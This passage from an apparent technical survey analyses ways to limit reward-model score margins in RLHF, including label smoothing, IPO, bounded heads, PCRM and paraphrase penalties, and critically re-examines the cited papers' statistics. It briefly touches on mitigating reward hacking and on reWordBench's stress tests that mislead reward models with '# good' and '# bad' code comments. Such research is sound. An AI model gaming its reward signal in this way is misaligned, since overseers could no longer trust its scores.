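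Limiting the gap has drawbacks. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is a constant shift from the reference policy, which may be too small to correct a strong initial mistake. If the reference policy is 400 times as likely to write the worse answer, a shift of 5 in the log ratio still leaves that answer almost three times as likely as the better one. IPO also controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), it doesn't keep each answer's probability close to its starting value.

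A separate reward model has no reference policy, so a squared loss could train every pair's score margin towards the same target, m. But this loss penalises margins above the target as heavily as those below it. With m = 1, a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 5 gets as large a correction as a wrongly ranked pair with a margin of −3. Using one target for all pairs also assumes that every recorded preference is equally strong.

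### A bounded output

The developer can also build the limit into the network. If z is the output of the linear head, the score

r = M tanh z

always lies between −M and M, and no margin can reach 2M. For M = 2, the limit is 4, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.982. For M = 1, the range that Razin and colleagues assume in their proofs, the limit is 2 and the probability can't exceed 0.88. The assumption about the labels is that no preference is ever stronger than e^(2M) to 1, or about 55 to 1 for M = 2.

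However, no finite z minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, so z keeps growing inside the network even though the final score barely changes. The tanh function is nearly flat far from zero, which makes confident mistakes hard to correct. If the preferred answer has z = −3 and the other has z = 3, the slope of tanh at both points is about 0.01, so the gradient is about 100 times smaller than it would be with the same scores and a slope of 1.

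High-scoring answers also become hard to tell apart. With M = 2, z values of 3 and 3.5 give scores of 1.990 and 1.996. In bfloat16, a common number format for language models, neighbouring values just below 2 are 0.008 apart, so rounding can make scores this close equal. Even best-of-n then cannot rank the tied answers.

The bound also makes the overall level of a prompt's scores matter. If the free constant C(x) puts all the scores for one prompt near 1.9, the best answer can score only about 0.1 above the rest before reaching the upper bound of 2. An ordinary linear head doesn't have this problem, but a bounded head works better with a centring penalty or another way to fix the level.

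### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the network's weights instead of its scores. Its effect is easiest to see when the developer has frozen the language model and trains only the head, with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖². For one pair whose hidden states are a distance d apart, the cheapest head that produces a margin of Δ has a length of Δ/d. The margin then stops where

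σ(−Δ) = λΔ/d².

With weight decay on the head at λ = 0.01, the limit on the gap between two scores is 3.36 for hidden states 1 apart and about 7.2 for hidden states 10 apart. If each score could be adjusted independently, the squared penalty on scores, label smoothing and IPO's squared loss would each give the same margin to every pair labelled once. Weight decay on the head instead allows larger margins between answers whose hidden states in the language model are already further apart. It relies on the assumption that answers with similar hidden states should get similar scores.

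This argument fails when the developer trains the whole network. The hidden states can then move apart, as Hong and colleagues found, so that a wide margin incurs little weight-decay penalty. Decay on the other weights also has little time to act. In the usual implementation, each update shrinks a weight by the learning rate times the decay setting. With Hong and colleagues' highest learning rate for their 3-billion-parameter models, 400 updates at a typical setting of 0.1 would shrink the weights by about 0.01%.

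Early stopping ends training before the margins get very large. For a single freely moving margin, stopping at t = 58 leaves a margin of 4, the same margin that a squared penalty with λ = 0.0045 produces. Unlike a penalty, early stopping never shrinks a margin that is already too wide, and its result depends on the learning rate as well as the number of steps.

The assumptions about labels behind early stopping depend on how the developer chooses the stopping point. A developer who trains for a fixed number of epochs makes no particular assumption about the labels, while one who stops when the held-out loss starts to rise uses disagreement between the model and new labels to set the scale of the scores.

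### Llama 2's margin term

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) introduced a loss with a margin term that is easy to mistake for a limit. Annotators rated how much better the preferred answer was, and Meta turned each rating into a number m, larger for clearer preferences. As *When Distance Distracts* gives it, the loss is

−log σ(Δ − m).

The loss −log σ(Δ − m) has gradient −σ(m − Δ) with respect to the margin Δ, which is the plain loss's gradient shifted to the right by m. At Δ = m the gradient is still −0.5, the value the plain loss has at Δ = 0. It shrinks as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so Δ has no finite optimum. In the single-margin example, a margin that would reach 4 under the plain loss reaches almost 5 with m = 1.

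The term therefore sets a soft minimum for the gap but no maximum. It is meant to separate clearly different answers more widely than nearly equal ones. Using the same ratings as targets in a squared loss, (Δ − m)², could limit the gap, but the developer would then have to trust that the ratings measure log odds.

*When Distance Distracts* also tested a variant that multiplies the plain loss by m. This gives clear preferences more weight in training, but each pair's loss still keeps falling no matter how large its margin gets.

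### The cost in ranking accuracy

The table gives average RewardBench scores from two papers. The first two rows come from *When Distance Distracts*, which compared these losses after training on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The other four come from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026), which made a similar comparison with 40,000 and 400,000 pairs from the same collection.

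| Base model and number of pairs | Plain loss | Label smoothing | Rating margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemma-2b-it, 80,000 | 72.25 | 69.95 | 71.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 80,000 | 75.24 | 74.39 | 74.15 |
| gemma-2b-it, 40,000 | 64.5 | 61.1 | 66.1 |
| gemma-2b-it, 400,000 | 68.2 | 70.6 | 70.2 |
| gemma-2-2b-it, 40,000 | 75.7 | 76.6 | 72.9 |
| gemma-2-2b-it, 400,000 | 77.5 | 79.2 | 74.6 |

*When Distance Distracts* attributes the worse results with label smoothing to weaker updates on hard pairs. Answers that differ by a single logical mistake often have similar hidden states, so their updates are already small. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 shrinks them further by subtracting 0.1 from the size of the gradient with respect to the margin. On gemma-2b-it, the largest drop was in reasoning, from 75.41 to 72.28. Combining smoothing with the paper's own method, which gives such pairs more weight, brought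 the average back up to 73.46, almost as high as with that method alone.

This explanation is only partly convincing. On the Llama model, smoothing slightly improved reasoning, from 71.70 to 72.52, and the largest drop was in safety. Smoothing also weakens the updates on easy pairs by a larger proportion than those on hard pairs. It removes 20% of the gradient at a margin of 0 and 84% at a margin of 2. Hard pairs therefore make up a larger share of the total update, although the update from each pair is smaller.

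Slower learning overall might explain the results better. *When Distance Distracts* trained for one epoch with stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't compensate for smaller gradients as Adam partly does. It did tune the learning rate for each loss, however. In Duan and colleagues' runs, smoothing hurt gemma-2b-it with 40,000 pairs but helped it with 400,000. Smoothing helped the newer Gemma model with both amounts.

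Chance could explain some of the differences too. *When Distance Distracts* repeated only the plain loss and its own method with other random seeds. Over five seeds, the difference between their average scores had an uncertainty of about 0.6 points. If that figure is a standard error, the difference between two single runs would typically vary by about 1.4 points. The rating margin's drop of 1.0 points on gemma-2b-it is within that range, and smoothing's drop of 2.3 points is not far outside it.

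Because RewardBench measures only ranking, these comparisons can show what smoothing costs but not whether it makes the margins more realistic.

### A Bayesian non-negative reward model

Duan and colleagues' own method puts its prior inside the reward model's head. It describes each answer by a list θ of 1,024 non-negative numbers, or factors, and uses a second list Φ to weight the factors for all answers. Apart from a shared constant, the score is

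r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄.

Each number in both lists has a Gamma(1, 1) prior, which has a mean of 1 and is densest at zero. The prior is meant to switch most factors off, so that the model relies less on misleading cues such as length. The network outputs a distribution for each factor, and values are sampled from it during training. The loss includes λ times the KL divergence between these distributions and the prior, with λ = 0.00001 in the main experiments.

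The method improves ranking. Trained on 40,000 pairs, gemma-2b-it averaged 72.5 on RewardBench with the method and 64.5 with the plain loss. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer is often longer, the method reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.49 to 0.12.

The results for trained policies are weaker than reported. Duan and colleagues trained two Llama policies with PPO and report that average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose by 12.2 points for one and 6.6 for the other. But the starting averages in their table don't match the individual scores, and recalculating from those scores gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the larger gain comes from one trivia benchmark, and for the second policy, training with four of the five competing reward models gives better results.

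The prior limits the scale of scores only very loosely. No factor can be negative, so scores cannot fall below zero, but they have no upper limit, and the prior allows scores of 100 and 0. If all the factors followed the prior exactly, the margin between two answers would have a standard deviation of 64.

The KL term pulls large factors back only weakly. In a simplified case with one factor and Φ fixed at 1, raising the preferred answer's factor by one point increases the KL penalty by about 0.00001, so the margin Δ stops growing only when σ(−Δ) is about that small. This happens when Δ is between 11 and 12, at odds of roughly 100,000 to 1. The random draws might restrain the scale more. If they sometimes reverse the order of two answers, larger scores increase the loss from those reversals, much as they do when labels conflict.

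Duan and colleagues also tried a prior weight ten times smaller and got a RewardBench average of 72.7, compared with 72.5 in the main setting. The improvement in ranking therefore probably comes from the structure of the head or the random draws rather than from the strength of the prior.

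## How does the similarity of two answers limit their score gap?

Label smoothing limits the margin to the same value for every pair, however similar the two answers are. The Prior Constraints-based Reward Model (PCRM; Zhou et al., 2024) gives each pair its own limit, based on how similar the two answers look. A short program computes the limit from the texts, so nobody has to rate the strength of each preference, as Meta's annotators did for Llama 2.

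### The loss

For one preference pair, the loss is

L = −log σ(Δ) − log σ(Δ* − Δ).

The term −log σ(Δ) is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The added term rises as the margin Δ widens, slowly at first and then steeply as Δ approaches and passes the margin limit Δ*. The limit is

Δ* = a/(Sim + b) + c,

where Sim is a similarity between 0 and 1 and a, b and c are constants that the developer picks. The more alike the answers are, the lower the limit. The constant a sets how strongly the limit responds to similarity, and c moves all the limits up or down together. Zhou and colleagues fix b at 0.001, only to avoid dividing by zero. Neither of their similarity measures uses the reward model's scores, so a pair's limit stays the same throughout training.

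The loss depends only on the margin, so PCRM, unlike a centring penalty, leaves the level of a prompt's scores free.

### Length ratio and embedding similarity

The simpler measure is the length of the shorter answer divided by the length of the longer one. An answer of 80 words and one of 100 words have a similarity of 0.8. The ratio doesn't depend on content, so two answers of equal length have a similarity of 1 even if they contradict each other.

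The other measure uses BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018. BERT reads the prompt and one answer together and returns an embedding, and Zhou and colleagues compare the embeddings for the two answers. They call the result cosine similarity, but their formula converts the cosine into an angle:

Sim = 1 − (angle between the embeddings, in degrees)/180.

Embeddings that point the same way have a similarity of 1. An angle of 18 degrees gives 0.9, 54 degrees gives 0.7 and a right angle gives 0.5. An ordinary cosine would be 0 at a right angle, and dividing a by cosines close to 0 would produce limits in the thousands. Converting the angle to a similarity in this way keeps the limit at a usable size for any pair likely to come up.

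BERT reads the prompt with each answer, so part of its input is always the same for both answers. This part is large in the summarisation experiments, where the prompt is a whole Reddit post and the answer is a short summary. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so Zhou and colleagues cut text from the start of the post when the total is too long, but the post usually still makes up most of the input. The shared text may be why the similarities in their plots lie between 0.9 and 1 for both tasks.

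### Where the margin stops growing

The derivative of the added term with respect to Δ is +σ(Δ − Δ*), so the full gradient is

dL/dΔ = −σ(−Δ) + σ(Δ − Δ*).

It is zero when −Δ = Δ − Δ*, which means

Δ = Δ*/2.

Training widens the margin below this point and narrows it above. Zhou and colleagues derive the same result, but they call Δ* the maximum margin, which can be misleading. A pair whose margin has reached Δ* is at twice its resting point, and the gradient narrows that margin about as strongly as the plain loss widens the margin of a tied pair.

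The table gives the limits for the constants that Zhou and colleagues used in their main experiments: a = 20 and c = −15 for embedding similarity, and a = 10 and c = −5 for the length ratio.

| Similarity | Limit Δ* (embedding) | Resting margin | Predicted probability | Limit Δ* (length) | Resting margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.98 | 2.49 | 0.92 | 4.99 | 2.50 |
| 0.95 | 6.03 | 3.02 | 0.95 | 5.52 | 2.76 |
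| 0.9 | 7.20 | 3.60 | 0.97 | 6.10 | 3.05 |
| 0.7 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 0.999 | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 24.9 | 12.5 | more than 0.9999 | 15.0 | 7.5 |

The top row is odd for a method meant to stop reward models from giving very different scores to answers that hardly differ. Identical answers always get the same score, whatever the loss. But training pulls two answers that differ only by a comma towards a margin of about 2.5, which predicts that 92 in 100 labellers will prefer the higher-scoring one. In the bottom row, the limit is finite but constrains very little, because a pair with a similarity of 0.5 can still reach odds of more than 200,000 to one.

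For the apple problem, a length ratio of 0.95 would give a resting margin of about 2.8, compared with the margins of 9.1 and 22.9 that Skywork's models gave the two answers.

The loss is also symmetric around the resting point, so margins of Δ and Δ* − Δ give the same loss. If the limit is 6, a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 8 has the same loss as a pair misranked by 2, and the gradient has the same magnitude for both. Label smoothing with a suitable error rate for each pair (8% for near copies, 0.1% at a similarity of 0.7) would have the same resting points but a much weaker gradient back towards them.

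When annotators disagree, the margin would stay finite even without the limit, but the limit still lowers it. Suppose nine out of ten annotators prefer the same answer and the two answers are similar enough for a limit of 5. The margin would stop at about 2.2 with the plain loss, and at about 1.8 with PCRM's loss on all ten labels.

### Is the derivation valid?

Zhou and colleagues derive the loss from a probability. They want the reward model to make it likely that the preferred answer is better, but by less than Δ*, and they compute this as

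P(difference < Δ*) × P(difference > 0) = σ(Δ* − Δ) · σ(Δ).

Multiplying probabilities this way is correct for independent events, such as two coin tosses. But these two events can't be independent, because if the difference is more than Δ*, it is also more than 0.

To compute the probability properly, suppose that each judge perceives a difference of Δ plus some random noise with a logistic distribution, which is one way to arrive at the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that the perceived difference lies between 0 and Δ* is then

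σ(Δ) − σ(Δ − Δ*) = (1 − e^(−Δ*)) · σ(Δ) · σ(Δ* − Δ).

The exact probability is Zhou and colleagues' product multiplied by a factor that doesn't contain Δ. With a limit of 6 and a margin of 3, their product is 0.907 and the exact probability is 0.905. Taking the logarithm turns the factor into an added constant, which disappears from the gradient, so training is the same with either expression even though the independence step is unjustified.

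The algebra of PCRM's probability is the same as in a model of ties that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. They assumed that a judge can't perceive very small differences and declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below some threshold. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write the probability of a tie in this model as a constant times two logistic functions. The interval for ties in this model is centred on zero, and shifting it to run from 0 to Δ* gives PCRM's probability.

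In the Rao-Kupper model, the judge reports ties. In PCRM's data, the annotator reported only which answer was better, not that the difference was smaller than Δ*. PCRM adds that bound as an assumption for every pair, based on the similarity of the texts.

It is therefore more natural to read the loss as two opposed ranking losses. The term −log σ(Δ* − Δ) is the Bradley-Terry loss for an imaginary contest that the losing answer wins after a head start of Δ* points. Each real label is thus paired with an imaginary label favouring the other answer, much like the imaginary games in Whelan's logistic prior. Because each added label brings its own opposing label, the resting margin is the same whether one annotator or ten prefer the same answer, as it is with a squared penalty added to every labelled row.

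Real tie labels are an alternative where available. In translation and summarisation experiments, Chen and colleagues added pairs of nearly equal quality to the DPO training data. When they labelled each of these pairs with an arbitrary-looking winner, the policy stayed closer to the reference policy but did worse at the task. Labelling the pairs as ties avoided the loss in performance. For translation, they picked the near-ties with an automatic quality score, which is more direct evidence of a small quality difference than similar wording or length.

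### Ranking accuracy

Zhou and colleagues tested PCRM on dialogue and summarisation. For dialogue they used AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and answers. It has 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 preference pairs, 20,000 unlabelled prompts for policy training and 2,000 examples for validation. For summarisation they used the Reddit posts and human comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, with 92,900 training pairs. They evaluated on a random tenth of the 50,700 test pairs to save computation.

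The PCRM experiments compare reward models trained with the plain loss, the two versions of PCRM, a fixed limit for all pairs, and random limits. The fixed and random limits are good controls because they could show whether the similarity matters or any limit would work.

| Reward model | Dialogue accuracy (%) | Summarisation accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain loss | 54.93 | 72.20 |
| Random limits | 54.13 | 71.70 |
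| Fixed limit | 54.40 | 71.70 |
| PCRM, length ratio | 55.87 | 72.50 |
| PCRM, embedding similarity | 56.53 | 72.60 |

All the dialogue models have accuracies close to the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model that orders 55 pairs in 100 correctly has learned little about these preferences, and a change in the width of its margins is unlikely to be the most important thing about it.

The gains are also small in absolute numbers. Zhou and colleagues don't state the size of the dialogue test set, but it probably has 750 pairs, because 22 of the 25 dialogue accuracies they report match a whole number of pairs out of 750. In that case, the plain model got 412 pairs right and the best PCRM model got 424. If the two models ranked 100 pairs differently, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 10. On summarisation, the gain of 0.4 points is about 20 pairs out of 5,070. If the models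 ranked a tenth of those pairs differently, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 22.

These calculations account only for variation from the choice of test pairs. Retraining the reward model with a different random seed would add more variation, and Zhou and colleagues don't report repeated training runs or error bars.

### How the constants affect accuracy

They also tried ten combinations of a and c. The limit columns in the table use the same formula with similarities of 1 and 0.9, roughly the range of embedding similarity in their plots.

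| a | c | Limit at 1 | Limit at 0.9 | Accuracy, embedding (%) | Accuracy, length (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −3 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 54.79 | 55.87 |
| 10 | −5 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 55.73 | 55.87 |
| 10 | −7 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 53.92 | 55.33 |
| 10 | −9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 52.26 | 51.60 |
| 20 | −13 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 53.73 | 55.33 |
| 20 | −15 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 56.53 | 55.73 |
| 20 | −17 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 54.80 | 55.47 |
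| 20 | −19 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 55.20 | 55.20 |
| 30 | −25 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 54.80 | 55.60 |
| 40 | −35 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 55.60 | 55.07 |

The tightest combination, a = 10 and c = −9, gave the lowest accuracy with both measures, which fits Zhou and colleagues' explanation that a very low limit conflicts with ranking. Otherwise, embedding similarity shows no clear pattern. At a = 20, accuracy goes from 53.73 to 56.53, then to 54.80 and 55.20, as the limit tightens. If the limit had a smooth effect with an optimum at c = −15, the neighbouring settings should have scored higher.

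The best accuracies in this table, 56.53 and 55.87, are also Zhou and colleagues' main dialogue results, so they seem to have chosen the constants on the same pairs they used for the final comparison. The best of ten tries is likely to be a lucky one. The ten embedding settings average 54.74, slightly below the plain model's 54.93, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would average about 56.6, almost the same as the reported 56.53.

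The length ratio does better. Nine of its ten settings beat the plain model, and only the tightest falls short. But all nine are compared with the same single plain run, and they usually beat it by less than a point, so most of these wins could be explained by that run scoring slightly low by chance. The summarisation results are a fairer test of the constants, because Zhou and colleagues used the same values as for dialogue. The gains there are 0.3 and 0.4 points.

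### Policies trained on the constrained scores

Zhou and colleagues trained policies with PPO on each reward model. They then used GPT-4 and PandaLM (a language model trained to compare answers) to judge each policy's answers against reference answers. The figures are the percentages of comparisons the policy won.

| Policy | Dialogue, PandaLM | Dialogue, GPT-4 | Summarisation, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
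| Before PPO | 65.75 | 55.77 | 41.83 |
| Plain loss | 72.73 | 60.13 | 70.53 |
| Random limits | 70.81 | 59.75 | 50.53 |
| Fixed limit | 69.34 | 60.71 | 52.21 |
| PCRM, length ratio | 73.52 | 62.30 | 71.87 |
| PCRM, embedding similarity | 75.91 | 62.61 | 72.52 |

PCRM beats the plain loss in every column, with both similarity measures. According to the abstract, it "significantly improves alignment performance", but the paper has no significance test. The dialogue evaluation used 805 instructions, so a gain from 60.13% to 62.61% amounts to about 20 answers. If the two win rates were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 2.4 points, about as large as the gain. The error is probably somewhat smaller because both policies answered the same instructions. Comparing the two policies' answers directly would have been more sensitive than comparing each with a reference.

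Zhou and colleagues checked whether the sampling settings mattered. They generated dialogue answers three times at each of several temperatures from 0 to 1 and averaged PandaLM's results. The policy trained with embedding similarity beat the plain one at every temperature, and the length-ratio policy beat it at most of them. This rules out a lucky batch of sampled answers, but not a lucky training run, because the same trained policies wrote all the answers.

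For summaries, they also used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, and BARTScore, which rates a text using a language model's probabilities. Higher scores are better for both.

| Policy | ROUGE-L | BARTScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before PPO | 22.93 | −6.31 |
| Plain loss | 25.10 | −5.17 |
| Random limits | 24.03 | −6.02 |
| Fixed limit | 24.87 | −6.09 |
| PCRM, length ratio | 22.76 | −4.90 |
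| PCRM, embedding similarity | 25.97 | −5.34 |

Each version of PCRM beats the plain loss on one measure and loses on the other. With the length ratio, word overlap falls slightly below its level before PPO. Zhou and colleagues attribute the conflict to the weak correlation of such measures with human judgement. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves GPT-4's evaluation as the only consistent evidence for summaries. They don't report how long the answers were, and because GPT-4 is biased towards long answers, a change in length could have produced a gain of two points without better content.

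### The collapse with fixed and random limits

Random and fixed limits produced summaries with win rates of 50.53% and 52.21%, about 20 points below those from the plain loss, although the corresponding reward models lost only half a point of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a limit is useful only if it carries information about the pair.

The paper's plots make this hard to accept. When embedding similarity is between 0.9 and 1, PCRM's limit is between 5.0 and 7.2, and the resting margin is between 2.5 and 3.6. A fixed limit of 6 would be nearly the same constraint and ought to produce nearly the same policy, but the two results are 20 points apart.

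Zhou and colleagues don't give the value of the fixed limit or the range of the random ones, and these values could explain the difference. If the fixed limit was 1, margins would have settled at 0.5 instead of about 3, the KL penalty would have been about six times as strong relative to the scores, and the policy would have stayed close to where it started. The BARTScore results fit this explanation, since the two control policies score −6.02 and −6.09, much nearer to the −6.31 before PPO than to the plain policy's −5.17. The dialogue results fit too. The plotted margins don't exceed 0.4 even under the plain loss, so a limit of 1 would have changed little, and GPT-4 judged the control policies to be about as good as the plain one.

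If this is right, a smaller KL coefficient would have prevented most of the damage, and the controls show the effect of a badly chosen scale more than the benefit of using similarity. A failed PPO run could also explain the results, though it would have had to happen twice. A useful control would set the fixed limit to the average of PCRM's limits on the same data, or shuffle PCRM's limits among the pairs. Either would keep the overall strength of the constraint but remove the information about similarity.

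### Did the limit affect training?

A constraint can improve a reward model only if the margins come near it. Zhou and colleagues plot margin against similarity for pairs from both tasks, with and without PCRM. In dialogue, they observe that PCRM removes the points in the upper right corner, where similar answers had relatively wide margins. They take this as confirmation that the constraint works.

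But the vertical axis of the dialogue plots ends at 0.4, far below the lowest resting margin of 2.5. The added gradient cancels less than 1% of the plain gradient for a pair with a similarity of 0.95 and a margin of 0.2, and only about 2.5% for near copies with a margin of 0.4. At these margins, PCRM's loss still pushes the two scores apart almost exactly as the plain loss does. Margins on the training pairs may have grown wider than those plotted, especially over three epochs, and the limit could then have acted on them. Otherwise, the cleaner corner more likely reflects ordinary variation between two training runs.

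In summarisation, the plotted margins reach 3 or 4, so the limit must have affected at least the widest ones. If the limit helps, summarisation should benefit more than dialogue. But accuracy rose by 0.4 points in summarisation and 1.6 in dialogue, and GPT-4's win rate rose by 1.99 and 2.48. These differences are small enough that the order could easily be chance, but the results don't support the proposed mechanism.

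PCRM is meant to control scores during reinforcement learning, but Zhou and colleagues don't show the scores during PPO for any of their reward models. They also don't report the KL coefficient or how far each policy moved from the reference policy. Their plots show only how finished reward models score pairs of answers, so they haven't tested whether PCRM keeps scores smaller while a policy trains on them.

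The paper also doesn't compare PCRM with a plain reward model rescaled to the same average spread, so some of the gains could come from a better balance with the KL penalty. For dialogue, however, the tiny margins suggest that scale was never a problem.

### The DPO variant

Zhou and colleagues applied the same limit to DPO, where the policy itself supplies the scores. Let h again be the change in the log odds between the two answers relative to the reference policy. DPO's implicit margin is βh, and putting it into PCRM's loss gives

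L = −log σ(βh) − log σ(Δ* − βh).

The signs in the published version are correct: the preferred answer's log ratio enters the limit term with a minus and the other answer's with a plus. As before, training stops widening the margin at half the limit, so the log odds come to rest at

h = Δ*/(2β).

IPO's target is 1/(2β), so the variant allows a shift Δ* times as large. With β = 0.1 and a limit of Δ* = 6, the preferred answer's log odds can rise by 30, compared with 5 under IPO. A shift of 30 multiplies the odds by about ten trillion, so the limit would hardly restrict an ordinary training run. It would matter more with a larger β, but Zhou and colleagues don't say which value they used.

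| Policy (dialogue) | PandaLM | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before DPO | 65.75 | 55.77 |
| DPO | 75.64 | 60.96 |
| DPO with limit, length ratio | 77.02 | 61.11 |
| DPO with limit, embedding similarity | 78.11 | 63.91 |

The gain of 2.95 points in GPT-4's win rate is slightly larger than the gain with PPO and, on its own, just as uncertain. But it comes from a separately trained policy, and two gains in the same direction are better evidence than one. The two results aren't fully independent, because both used the same evaluation instructions and judges. With the length ratio, GPT-4's win rate rose by 0.15 points, or about one answer in 805.

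### Replications and later methods

A brief literature search found no independent replication of PCRM. Other developers had apparently made little use of Zhou and colleagues' code by April 2025. At that time, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed 18 stars and one fork for the repository, with no changes since July 2024.

Research on pair-specific margins has continued, but mostly in another direction. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) requires a wider score gap when two answers are similar, which is close to the reverse of PCRM's rule. The paper discusses Llama 2's margin but not PCRM.

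Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, take the margin from the reward model's own language-modelling ability instead of from similarity. They built it for role-playing chatbots, where people often disagree about which reply suits a character better. The method computes the usual next-token loss on each answer and sets

M = (loss on the other answer) − (loss on the preferred answer).

M is large when the preferred answer is much easier for the model to predict, which they interpret as confidence that the label is right. Their ranking loss is −log σ(Δ − M), and they add a term that preserves the model's ability to write role-play dialogue. They report a 13% improvement over the plain Bradley-Terry loss in ranking role-play answers.

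In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger. If A beats B more clearly than C beats D, the model's current score gap between C and D becomes the margin that the gap between A and B should exceed. When they applied this to DPO, training became unstable because the gap between C and D could itself grow without bound and make the loss explode. To prevent this, they clipped that gap to a fixed range and computed it with a slowly updated copy of the policy.

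All three methods subtract their margin inside the logistic function, as Llama 2 does, so the loss on a pair keeps falling however wide the gap between its scores becomes. Even the clipping by Chittepu and colleagues caps only the required gap, and training can produce a larger one. Chittepu and colleagues do report confidence intervals over six random seeds. Similar intervals for PCRM would have made its gains of two or three points much easier to interpret.

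## Should similar answers get similar scores?

PCRM allows a smaller score margin between two similar answers than between two dissimilar ones, while APLOT, the method from Li and colleagues, requires a larger one. PCRM's rule can be right when the answers are similar in quality, and APLOT's when they are similar only in wording.

The case for a small margin between two scores is strongest when the answers are paraphrases. Suppose a user asks for two animals that live in the ocean. "Dolphin and shark" and "Shark and dolphin" are equally good answers. If a reward model scores them five points apart, a policy trained on it will learn to put one animal first for no reason.

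The assumption also has some support in real preference data. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a sentence-embedding model to measure the similarity of answer pairs in UltraFeedback, and compares it with the difference between GPT-4's scores for the two answers. Similarity fell as the score difference grew, but with a lot of variance. Similar answers therefore tend to be closer in quality, though this may not hold for a particular pair.

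### How reward models react to rewording

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested in *reWordBench* whether reward models keep their rankings when the text is altered without changing which answer is better. They altered pairs of answers from RewardBench in 28 ways. Some changes use fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, or target code, maths and safety prompts. They mainly looked at rankings instead of scores, because a change such as adding quotation marks might justifiably lower both answers' scores.

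They tested seven ordinary reward models and three language models that compare two answers directly. The table shows the percentage of pairs that Skywork's 8- and 27-billion-parameter reward models ranked correctly before and after each change.

| Change | Skywork, 8 billion | Skywork, 27 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 85 → 82 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 83 → 68 |
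| Swapped answer formats (maths) | 95 → 73 | 91 → 71 |
| Shortened Python code | 93 → 91 | 80 → 62 |
| Misleading comments (code) | 93 → 22 | 80 → 39 |

The last change adds "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. That test is deliberately unfair, but both models lost about 15 points under paraphrasing, which is a fair test. Some of that loss may have come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, since Wu and colleagues made only small-scale manual checks.

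The maths result reveals a flaw in RewardBench. Every correct maths solution in it puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one puts it under an "# Answer" heading. Swapping the formats lowered accuracy by about 20 points, so both models had been relying partly on format.

### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

To make a reward model more consistent, Wu and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase each answer. For an answer y with rating s and paraphrase y′, the loss is

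(r(x, y) − s)² + λ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))², with λ = 10.

The first term gives each score a finite target, so this experiment doesn't test whether scores would grow without limit. The second term penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase, whereas PCRM's loss pulls the margin between two nearly identical answers towards about 2.5. A developer could also add the second term to the Bradley-Terry loss.

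The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly before and after the reWordBench changes.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | With paraphrase penalty | Drop, standard | Drop, penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 | 15.3 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 | 16.6 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 | 15.8 |

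Wu and colleagues highlight in their abstract that the penalty roughly halves the drop in accuracy from original to altered pairs on Chat Hard. But more than half of that improvement comes from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs, while accuracy on the altered pairs rose by 3.6 points. On Safety, the penalised model was less accurate on both kinds of pair. They argue that overfitting inflates accuracy on the original pairs, which is plausible for maths, given the format cue.

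The penalty helped more than the extra data alone. When the reward model was trained on the paraphrases as ordinary examples with the same ratings, the drop on Chat Hard was 12.9 points.

Oddly, the penalty barely reduced the drop from paraphrasing on Chat Hard, from 6.6 points to 6.4, while the average drop from the other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The penalty may make the model less sensitive to small changes in text generally. That helps with typos but could also make the model miss small changes that matter, which fits its lower accuracy on the original pairs.

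Wu and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers, and fine-tuned a policy on answers chosen this way. A language-model judge preferred the results from the penalised reward model in up to 59% of comparisons with the standard one. Among answers of nearly equal length, the figures were 58% and 57% for best-of-64 on two sets of prompts, and 52% for the fine-tuned policy. Each figure is based on only 100 to 250 comparisons, so 52% is indistinguishable from a tie. Both methods depend only on the order of the scores, so any gain must come from better ranking. Llama-3-70B-Instruct both wrote the paraphrases and judged the results, which is a reason for caution.

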